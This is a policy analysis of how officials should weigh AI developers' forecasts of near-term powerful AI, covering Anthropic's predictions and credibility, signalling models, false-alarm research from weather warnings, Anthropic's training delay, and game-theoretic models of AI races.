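**Long autonomous work.** AI has managed tasks that last hours and, in some cases, days, but there is little evidence that it can work for weeks without help. In METR's test, Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours. OpenAI's research intern can complete some tasks that would take a person a few days. But OpenAI measured task length by the time a person would need, and an agent may finish much sooner. The submission describes AI that reasons through a task for "hours, days, or even weeks", which could mean either the time a person would need or the time the AI spends working.

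A capable employee also asks for clarification before making a mistake. OpenAI's researchers had to intervene in most of the longer tasks that succeeded, so they often could not leave the agents unsupervised for a working day, let alone a week.

**Control of physical equipment** is the property with the least evidence behind it. In November 2026, according to 金融界, Anthropic announced that its researchers had worked out the structure of a vault, a large protein particle, with Claude's help. They had also shortened one purification process from about three days to 90 minutes. Helping people run a laboratory falls short of running one. However, the submission's standard is low, because AI need only be able to control equipment through digital connections. AI might meet that standard in a laboratory that is already automated but not in an ordinary one.

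Anthropic left two other parts of Amodei's definition out of the submission. A company must be able to run millions of copies of the model, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and the copies must be able to work separately or together. The submission therefore described something easier to build than the "country of geniuses" in the essay it cited.

Amodei has not claimed that powerful AI is here. In November he wrote that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain", which fits the mixed results above. A company might have a stronger model that it has not released, and outsiders would then learn only later that the forecast had come true.

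### How sceptics and outside forecasters did

Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, disagreed with Amodei's code forecast the week Amodei made it, saying he expected AI to write "more like 20-30%" of code (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 AI wrote about 50% of the code at Anthropic, so Krishna's forecast was 20 to 30 percentage points too low and Amodei's was 40 points too high. A year later AI wrote over 90%, at least 60 points more than Krishna expected. He gave no date and may have been thinking of ordinary companies, where AI's share could be much lower. But an official who had planned around his number would have badly underestimated AI's share at the companies building the most advanced AI.

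Critics who said in September 2025 that the forecast had failed were right that it missed its deadline. But AI was writing most of Anthropic's code by the following autumn, so anyone who concluded that this would take many years was wrong.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars, help with programming and talk like people. He said that others gave reasons why this could not happen, but that it did. This is Amodei's own account, and people tend to remember the predictions they got right, so it should count for less than a forecast published at the time.

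Many outside forecasts can't be judged yet. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task. That is later than Altman and Hassabis expect, but nobody will know for years who was closer. The Redwood author who pointed out that Amodei's forecast was wrong also expects slower progress than Anthropic does. In October 2025, the author's median forecast for when the leading AI company would fully automate its research engineering was around the start of 2032, though the author considered a date before 2029 plausible.

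That forecast and Clark's, about a model fully training its successor, concern similar milestones, so they can be set against each other at the end of 2028. Suppose "plausible" means 25%, and treat the two milestones as one:

| By the end of 2028 | Clark's score, at 60% | Redwood author's score, at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reaches the milestone | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| AI does not reach it | 0.36 | 0.06 |

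## Would a mistaken or self-interested warning cost developers their credibility?

Officials have two reasons to doubt a developer's timeline forecast: the company may gain from it, and it may be wrong. Doubts about motive already weaken developers' warnings in Washington, whether or not those doubts are fair. A wrong date would also reduce trust somewhat, but studies of weather warnings suggest that people forgive false alarms more readily than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. They also suggest that a forecaster who gives a probability loses less trust when wrong.

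### What an official can learn from an interested party

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off, whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a message. In their model, the sender knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener acts after hearing the message. Both want the action to fit the facts, but the sender always wants a somewhat stronger action than the listener does.

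Suppose the urgency of preparing for powerful AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a company wants the government to act 0.1 more urgently than the government would choose for itself. The company can't credibly report the exact number. Officials would assume it had inflated the number and adjust it down, and the company, expecting this, would inflate it more. It can credibly say only whether urgency is below or above 0.3. Officials who hear "below" act at 0.15, the middle of that range, and officials who hear "above" act at 0.65, the middle of the other. A company that knows the true value is exactly 0.3 would like action at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. If the gap between what the two sides want reaches 0.25, officials learn nothing from the message.

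By this reasoning, officials can believe a company with a modest stake about roughly how soon AI will arrive, but should put little weight on any precise date it gives. The model understates how much officials can learn, because it has only one sender, one message and no way to check. In practice, officials can compare several companies, ask outsiders and look up old forecasts.

A second calculation, also with invented numbers, shows how large the discount might be. An official thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will arrive soon. Assume for now that the company knows the answer. It says "soon" 90% of the time when AI is near and 60% of the time when it is not, because the word attracts investors. In 100 such cases, AI is near in 30, and the company says so in 27 of them. It also says "soon" in 42 of the other 70. The official therefore hears "soon" 69 times, and it is true in 27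 of those, or 39%, so the warning raises the official's estimate by only nine points.

Now suppose the company does something expensive, which it would do 50% of the time if AI were near and 5% of the time if not. The official would see this in 15 of the 30 cases where AI is near and in 3.5 of the 70 where it is not, so the official's belief that AI is near rises to 81%. This is a costly signal, an act that a sender would find too expensive unless it believed what it was saying.

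| What the official sees | How often, if AI is near | How often, if it is not | Official's belief, starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company says "soon" | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| The company says "not soon" | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| The company takes the costly step | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| The same step, by a company whose own belief is right 80% of the time | 41% | 14% | 56% |

The size of the sacrifice a company makes to back up its warning matters less than who would be willing to make it. Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can be evidence of ability to an employer, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find it easier to get. If a company would make the same sacrifice just as readily without believing in short timelines, officials can't treat it as evidence that the company believes in them.

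Reassurance from a company that profits from excitement is also more informative than its warnings. Hearing "not soon" lowers the official's estimate from 30% to 10%, a larger change than hearing "soon" produces. A costly step can show only whether the company is sincere. The company could still be wrong, even after spending a fortune, so the last figure in the table is 56% rather than 81%.

Experiments on persuasion suggest that people are less swayed by sources they distrust, at least at first. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about whether an atomic submarine could yet be built, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the topics, nearly a quarter of readers moved towards the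 article's view when they trusted the source, compared with fewer than one in ten when they distrusted it. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the claim better than its source. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) found that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued against his own interest, for tougher prosecution.

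The subjects were students rather than officials, and none of this concerned AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied warnings about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. But the experiments varied only what the headlines said, not who gave the warning, so the results can't show how much credibility a warning loses when it comes from a company that sells AI.

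### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

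Clark called the attack "perplexing" and described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President Vance's views on AI and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman had defended the company. Market Briefs quotes Amodei as promising to keep "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". Amodei also pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law the company had backed exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

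The exemption for small companies is a fair answer to the claim that the law is meant to crush start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of self-interest. A company might also want rules that are harder for its large rivals to follow. For example, a law requiring outside evaluators would change less at Anthropic, which already works with some voluntarily, than at a rival that had none.

Sacks had an interest too. He is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally gain from light regulation. He could have made his accusation whether or not it was true, so an official should discount it for the same reason as Clark's essay. Even if Sacks was right about the motive, that would show only that Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, not that powerful AI was far away.

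Evidence from 2026 complicates the charge further. According to 李 in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a letter from the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, made public on 6 October, described a draft framework that White House officials had written in May. The framework would have required a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the administration then made the framework voluntary.

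If those reports are accurate, Anthropic opposed a strict rule at about the time Amodei was publicly asking for mandatory testing. That counts against Sacks's theory, because a company using fear to obtain regulation would presumably have accepted the rule. Anthropic may have disliked only the details, such as the length of the delay, but an official who knew of the objection could still reasonably wonder how much regulation the company really wanted.

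### Moreno's letter and the price of a warning

Sacks thought that frightening people was good for Anthropic's business, but a year later Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, thought the company's warnings contradicted its business. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter that Moreno sent on 5 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction".

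In the letter, Moreno quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Moreno also cited Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and Amodei, who had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could strengthen national security and defend against the threats he described.

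The two critics' theories have opposite implications for an official. If warnings drive investors away, each one costs Anthropic money and officials should take it more seriously. If warnings attract investors, Anthropic loses nothing by issuing them and officials should give them less weight. The limited evidence favours the second possibility. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) found in September that investors were largely untroubled by talk of AI killing everyone, and that the prospect of superintelligence was "surprisingly bullish" for AI companies in the short term. Anthropic then raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It might have raised more without the warnings, but they didn't ruin the sale. This makes commercial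 sense, because if AI will soon be immensely powerful, the company selling it may soon be immensely valuable.

Anthropic has suffered more politically. In September a memo attacking effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research, circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The memo claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of its builders, though he has said he does not belong to the movement. Some months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

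A company that did not believe its own warnings would have had good reason to drop them before that point, so the hostility is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though it is hard to say how much. Curi and Caputo's sources mentioned Amodei's politics as well as his focus on safety, so he might have become a target anyway. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had also called for slower development. The hostility also makes the officials with the most power over AI policy less willing to listen, and losing access to them may have offset the credibility Anthropic gained with other officials.

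### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

When an official repeats a developer's forecast, critics may question the official's judgement as well as the developer's. In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that when the current budget was negotiated, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission* quotes her as then adding, "Now we expect this to happen already next year".

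The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter from 73 scientists on 10 November asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, more than 200 had signed, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). The signatories believed she had relied on claims by technology executives, which they called marketing driven by profit and ideology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. They also asked the Commission to examine what companies say about their products and to look for impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

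By the end of 2026, her statement had held up better than the letter. In mathematics, AI had by then solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which goes well beyond approaching human reasoning. But the scientists mainly objected to her evidence, and they had a point, because a forecast can come true even if the person repeating it had no good reason to believe it. The phrase "approach human reasoning" also has no defined test, so her critics could still deny that AI has done so.

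Von der Leyen had also turned a possibility into an expectation. Amodei's October 2024 essay, for instance, had hedged the same date. Officials who repeat the date without the hedge risk embarrassment if it proves wrong. They risk much less if they tell voters that a company puts the chance at 30% and that independent scientists think it is lower.

### Is Anthropic's training delay a costly signal?

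On 30 November 2026, Amodei presented several voluntary steps "as a demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wanted Congress to pass. He was, in effect, giving something up to show that he meant what he said. The most prominent step was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He stressed that no security incident had forced the decision.

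*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which a company would be less likely to do for show.

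Other evidence suggests that the delay set Anthropic back very little. Only pretraining stopped, and the rest of its research went on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thought was a slight underestimate. A less prominent promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one, seemed likely to slow progress more. If Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more of the research, the wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

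Investors did not treat the announcement as bad news. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly in a volatile autumn for AI shares, and buyers may have been reacting to something else. Still, a clearly expensive step would not normally raise the share price.

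Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer has given anything up. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Someone else replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would tempt an employee to expose it. That is reasonable, but it assumes employees would agree on what counts as fake.

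As in the earlier table, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely such a delay is from a company that believes powerful AI is near than from one that doesn't. Suppose the probabilities are 30% and 15%, because even a company that doesn't believe it might delay to look responsible before a new Congress sits, having just sold shares. The official's belief would then rise from 30% to 46%, which is higher than words alone raised it but far below 81%. The delay is also mainly evidence that the company sees danger, and only indirectly evidence of when it expects powerful AI. A company could postpone training because it feared that spies would steal the model, even if it expected powerful AI in 2035.

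Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took a similarly mixed view of the company's record, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice for reasons outsiders can't easily see. In September, after some temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. A delay would be a stronger signal if outside evaluators confirmed what Anthropic's chips were doing in the meantime.

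#### A company that was speeding up

Anthropic announced the delay less than four weeks after METR reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks on the question. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that extra computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

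The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It also applies only to tasks specified well enough for a program or another model to grade.

At double speed, stopping all work for six weeks would lose about as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have a year earlier. But Anthropic did not stop all work, and its models could keep helping with any research that didn't depend on the new pretraining run. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, so six weeks may turn out to be small compared with the time AI saves the company.

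Anthropic's acceleration of AI development doesn't show whether Amodei was sincere in calling for a slowdown. A critic could call it hypocritical to do both, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that he published his September appeal while METR was still carrying out its review. But Amodei asked for all the leading companies to slow down together, and someone who fears a race can sincerely want that while refusing to slow down alone.

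METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately, which is a rarer kind of evidence. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

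A company inflating its progress to frighten regulators would have played the number up, so this counts against Sacks's theory. But playing the number down could also serve Anthropic, because a company has an incentive to stay below the early warning thresholds it sets for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of these thresholds.

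An official therefore can't correct for Anthropic's interests by assuming that it always exaggerates. Anthropic may make AI sound more advanced when it wants a law or an investor, and less advanced when a high number would create obligations. METR's review helps only partly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Officials have to trust METR's judgement of material they cannot see.

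### What false alarms do to later warnings

Even a sincere company can be wrong. Most research on how mistaken warnings affect credibility concerns weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and everyone soon finds out whether they were right.

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether this makes people careless in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent warnings in each area that had been false, allowing for other things that affect how deadly a tornado is. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

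This is the best evidence for a false-alarm effect, because casualties depend on what people did rather than what they told an interviewer. But nobody assigned false alarms to areas at random, so areas with many of them may differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

Surveys have given different answers. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. People did not know the rate and generally believed that warnings were more accurate than they were, which would make it hard for false alarms to reduce their trust in forecasters.

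Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied a more memorable false alarm in *Crying Wolf* (1998). Hurricane Bertha threatened the South Carolina coast in July 1996, and Hurricane Fran that September. The authorities told people to leave both times, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Cutter surveyed coastal residents and found that the unnecessary evacuation in July had little influence on who left in September. People judged the storm for themselves, using other information besides the official order.

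Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms experimentally in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but they faced a large penalty if untreated roads froze. They saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, while lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

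Joslyn and LeClerc found something similar in three earlier experiments with the same kind of task, published in 2012 as *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. As the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a single temperature grew reluctant to act on them. People who also saw a probability were less reluctant and trusted the forecast more.

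The salting task shows why a good warning system has to produce false alarms. Suppose salting the roads costs one-sixth as much as the damage from an untreated freeze. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six. On a night with a 20% chance, the right advice is to salt, even though the roads won't freeze on four out of five such nights. Tornado warnings seem to involve a close trade-off too. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

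Preparations for powerful AI can work the same way. If a minister starts a three-year project because of a 35% chance that AGI will arrive before the project opens, there is a 65% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then. Starting the project might still have been the right decision.

### From tornadoes to a forecast about AI

People in tornado country hear many warnings and can judge roughly how often they are wrong. A developer's forecast of powerful AI is closer to a single event, so false alarm rates measured over years are weak evidence of what one miss would do. The hurricane study is a better match because it covered one expensive false alarm soon followed by a second warning, and it found little harm. But residents knew that Hurricane Bertha was real because it had struck the next state. By the same reasoning, a forecast that powerful AI would arrive in 2027 would do less damage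 to a developer's credibility if it arrived in 2029 than if progress had stalled and there was no sign of it arriving.

Weather warnings are also easier to check, because the storm either comes or doesn't, usually within hours or days. With AI, the company and its critics can argue for years about whether a forecast came true, as they did over Amodei's prediction about code. Such an argument may damage trust more than an honest miss, because a company that redefines its terms to defend a failed forecast looks evasive as well as wrong.

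The biggest difference between the weather service and an AI developer is that the weather service sells nothing, so people can attribute its errors to the difficulty of forecasting. If a developer's wrong forecast helped it raise money, officials may decide that it never believed the forecast. Each such error can therefore damage a developer's credibility more than the weather studies suggest.

How much trust should one miss cost? Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a company judges probabilities well or that it exaggerates, in which case the events it forecasts happen half as often as it claims. The official's confidence in the company would then change like this:

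| Chance the company gave | Confidence after a miss, starting from 50% | Confidence if the event happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 9% | 67% |
| 70% | 32% | 67% |
| 30% | 45% | 67% |
| 10% | 49% | 67% |

A company stands to gain 17 points of confidence whether it said 95% or 30%, but it stands to lose 41 points if it said 95% and only 5 if it said 30%. So a company that believes the probability is 30% can warn early without risking much, provided that officials remember the number. If they remember only that the company predicted AGI, they will treat it as though it had given a probability near the top of the table.

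Even if a company states its forecast as a probability, opponents may distort how politicians remember it. Moreno cited the probabilities that Hubinger and Amodei gave as examples of "panic-inducing commentary", without disputing them. Stating a probability protects a company's credibility with people who check forecasts against outcomes, but the politicians it most needs to persuade may not do so.

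Developers also share a reputation. An official who has heard forecasts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may recall only that "the AI companies" said transformative AI would arrive by 2027. If it doesn't, a company that had always said 2032 could lose trust along with the others. Each developer gets all the attention from its own bold forecast but suffers only part of the loss of trust if the forecast fails, which encourages developers to make more bold forecasts than is good for the industry.

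Silence can also damage trust. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter next time. Failing to warn of a tornado is also an error. If a developer privately expected powerful AI within two years, told nobody and turned out to be right, officials would have reason to think it had kept quiet on purpose.

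## Do warnings of near-term powerful AI make a race more likely?

A warning that powerful AI is near can encourage a race, mainly if officials also believe a rival might build it first. Forecasts helped speed up the American atomic bomb and missile programmes, though the Second World War and the Soviet launch of Sputnik also played a large part. US officials were already talking about an AI contest with China before Anthropic and OpenAI sent their forecasts to the White House in 2025. A new warning is therefore more likely to intensify a race than to start one.

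### From a forecast to a race

Karnofsky feared in 2023 that governments would care too much about beating other countries to powerful AI. A developer's forecast could feed that tendency in three steps:

1. Officials accept that a decisive technology is near. A technology is decisive if whoever gets it first gains a large advantage over everyone else.
2. They infer that a rival may get it first.
3. They give up some caution in order to go faster. The rival notices and does the same.

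Officials may stop at step 1 because they don't believe the forecast, as was apparently true of most members of Congress in 2025. Or they may believe the date but doubt that the technology is decisive. If AI spreads like electricity, a country that builds it a year late loses little.

At step 2, the rival may be far behind, short of chips or not trying. Governments can partly check this through their intelligence agencies. But agencies make mistakes, and officials who would race in their rival's place may assume that the rival is racing.

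Step 3 fails if officials can go faster without taking less care, for example by approving power stations sooner. It may also fail if they fear the technology more than they fear the rival and look for an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as AI policy driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others do. A government that races in this sense avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals' developers. By that definition, a minister who responds to a forecast by building a testing laboratory isn't racing, even if the minister also wants the country to lead.

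Officials can reach step 3 without any forecast. The White House called its 2025 plan *Winning the Race* and gave no date for AGI.

### A model of rival teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much risk rival teams would take to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

- Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
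- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

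A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a high µ means capability matters more than skipping precautions. The model assumes that every team settles on the safety level that is its best response to the others.

That level depends on whether each team knows no team's capability (no information), only its own (private information), or every team's (public information). For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

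With no information, each team has an even chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety level from 100% to 99%, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.5%. But it also accepts a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore stay completely safe.

With private information, each team's best safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 will probably win, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A team with a capability of 0.4 will probably lose, so it lowers its safety level to 0.2 to improve its odds. The stronger team still wins every time, so most of the danger comes from races in which both teams are weak. On average, the risk of disaster is 33%.

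With public information, the gap between the teams' capabilities determines the risk. Suppose they are 1.6 and 1.5. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will cut its own safety to overtake the leader whenever that leaves it some chance of success. The leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1, the size of the gap, because its rival would then need to drop all precautions just to draw level. The risk of disaster is then 90%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead, the gap would be 1.2 and the leader could be completely safe.

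In both of these races, the risk would have been 20% with private information. Knowing about the rival makes an uneven race safer and a close race far more dangerous. Close races are common in the model. The gap is under 1 in three-quarters of cases, and the leader then takes at least some risk. The average risk with public information is 42%.

The same formulas show how much the number of teams and their enmity matter, again with a µ of 2:

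| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Private information can be more dangerous than public information. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public.

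The useful result is that a leader's caution depends on how close it thinks its rival is. The percentages are not estimates for real AI, since nobody can measure a country's enmity on this scale.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. It models two states competing over a dangerous military technology and includes a number for decisiveness, which is how reliably a small lead turns into victory. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

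Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck plays a smaller part, because a state then gains more by cutting corners. Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In an example with strong enmity, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. When luck plays a large part, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, so knowing that they are close does less harm. States that learn they are far apart still compete less.

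The risk is also higher if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state's precautions then protect it only partly, so each has less reason to take them.

### Who is ahead, and when the technology will arrive

Both models are mainly about who is ahead, while a timeline briefing is about when the technology will arrive. An official who hears that AGI is as likely as not by 2028 doesn't learn whether the United States is ahead of China, so the models' results on the dangers of public information don't apply directly to a forecast.

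A date can still affect the race. Armstrong and colleagues noted that AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build, so in effect they did not know their own capability. They could learn it from a credible forecast. In the two-team case with an enmity of 1, the risk rises from zero to 33% when the teams move from no information to private information, where each knows its own capability but not its rival's.

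Forecasts may also change how decisive officials think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that foresee rapid progress, or that are sure of the main technical facts, to see a race as more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take, and it drastically increased funding. This suggests that a forecast that is honest about its uncertainty is less likely to cause haste than a confident one. But officials could be sure that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still not know which country will build it.

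At least one model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), includes timing directly. Developers need a certain number of rounds, few or many, to reach "AI supremacy". Those who take precautions pay extra and move more slowly. A large prize a few rounds away is a stronger reason to hurry than the same prize hundreds of rounds away. However, the model assumes that only the developer who skips precautions suffers the consequences, while a disaster with powerful AI could affect everyone.

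A warning that powerful AI is near might also provoke an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Bas and Coe (2016) on how a strong state responds when a weaker one is developing new weapons. In that work, the estimated time until the weapons were finished predicted preventive war better than the existence of the programme did. A government that expected a rival to have powerful AI within two years might likewise try to sabotage the rival's data centres instead of racing.

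Developers can also turn a forecast into a claim about who is ahead by adding a comparison. OpenAI did this in March 2025, when it wrote to the White House that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

### The atomic bomb

On 11 October 1939, the economist Alexander Sachs told President Roosevelt about a letter Albert Einstein had written with the physicist Leo Szilard. They warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day. Roosevelt had set up a committee by 19 October.

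The letter contained most of the elements that could lead to a race: a powerful weapon, a dangerous rival and a request to act, but it did not say when a bomb might be ready.

Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mattered. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital". Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that its absence would have changed the outcome much. Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission, and the committee he set up in response to the letter mostly produced reports. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. Wellerstein thinks that if the work had not moved beyond that point, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

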